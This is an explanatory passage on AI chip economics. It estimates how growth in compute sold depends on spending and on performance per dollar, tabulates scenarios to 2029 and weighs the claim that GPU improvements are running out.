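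History is also weaker evidence than it seems. People remember the trends that continued, such as the rising speed of AI chips, and it is easy to identify in hindsight what replaced each exhausted gain. Other trends, such as rising clock speeds and improving Bitcoin-mining designs, ended without a replacement.

### What slower chips would mean for total computing power

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. That total equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar. Performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, so spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 / 1.49).

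Direct measures of spending are consistent with this. The purchases in Epoch AI's price data add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a 1.6-fold rise. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since early 2023, though this includes buildings and equipment other than chips.

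The split is approximate because the two growth rates use different units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts peak dense 8-bit operations, while performance per dollar is measured in bit-operations, so it includes the gain from Blackwell Ultra's fast 4-bit arithmetic. Neither measures the share of peak performance that buyers achieve.

The table shows what happens if performance per dollar grows more slowly. The middle columns apply if buyers keep increasing computing power 2.5-fold a year, and the last column applies if they keep increasing their spending 1.7-fold a year.

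| Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Spending growth needed | Chip spending in 2029 (trillion dollars) | Computing growth if spending does not speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold (since 2023) | 1.7-fold | 1.6 | 2.5-fold |
| 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.7 | 2.2-fold |
| 1.2-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.7 | 2.0-fold |
| none | 2.5-fold | 7.7 | 1.7-fold |

The 1.3-fold row matches the historical rate that Epoch AI uses in a forecast, and the 1.2-fold row is close to the gain in 16-bit computing per dollar since the A100. The bottom row shows the result if Dettmers's claim is literally true.

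If computing power per dollar improved 1.2-fold a year, buyers would have to more than double their chip spending every year for the chips sold in 2029 to have 39 times the computing power of those sold in 2025. Chips alone would then cost $3.7 trillion a year by 2029. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that total AI investment, including data centers, will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If buyers kept to their present spending path, the chips sold in 2029 would have 16 times the computing power of those sold in 2025.

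Scaling could continue even in the case shown in the bottom row. Better GPUs never offset most of the exponential cost of progress, although Dettmers writes that they used to cancel it. The computing used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while its cost has grown 3.5-fold. If performance per dollar stopped improving and training budgets kept growing at that rate, the computing used in training runs would still grow 3.5-fold a year. A year after Dettmers predicted that scaling had one or two years left, the computing power sold was still growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin.

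Budgets can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long, though, which is a stronger reason to expect a slowdown than the state of GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. For now, they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

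To keep quadrupling its compute each year, the industry would have to raise spending 2.7-fold a year if performance per dollar kept growing 1.49-fold, and 3.3-fold a year if it grew 1.2-fold. Epoch AI considers even a yearly doubling feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Spending would therefore limit the growth of compute even if chips kept improving at the same rate, and slower improvement would tighten that limit.

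Epoch AI doesn't expect such a slowdown to become a complete halt, partly because chips accumulate. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, about two-thirds of it in 2025. If they sold as much each year as they did in 2025, with no growth in spending and no better chips, the total would still triple by the end of 2028, as long as few older chips were retired.
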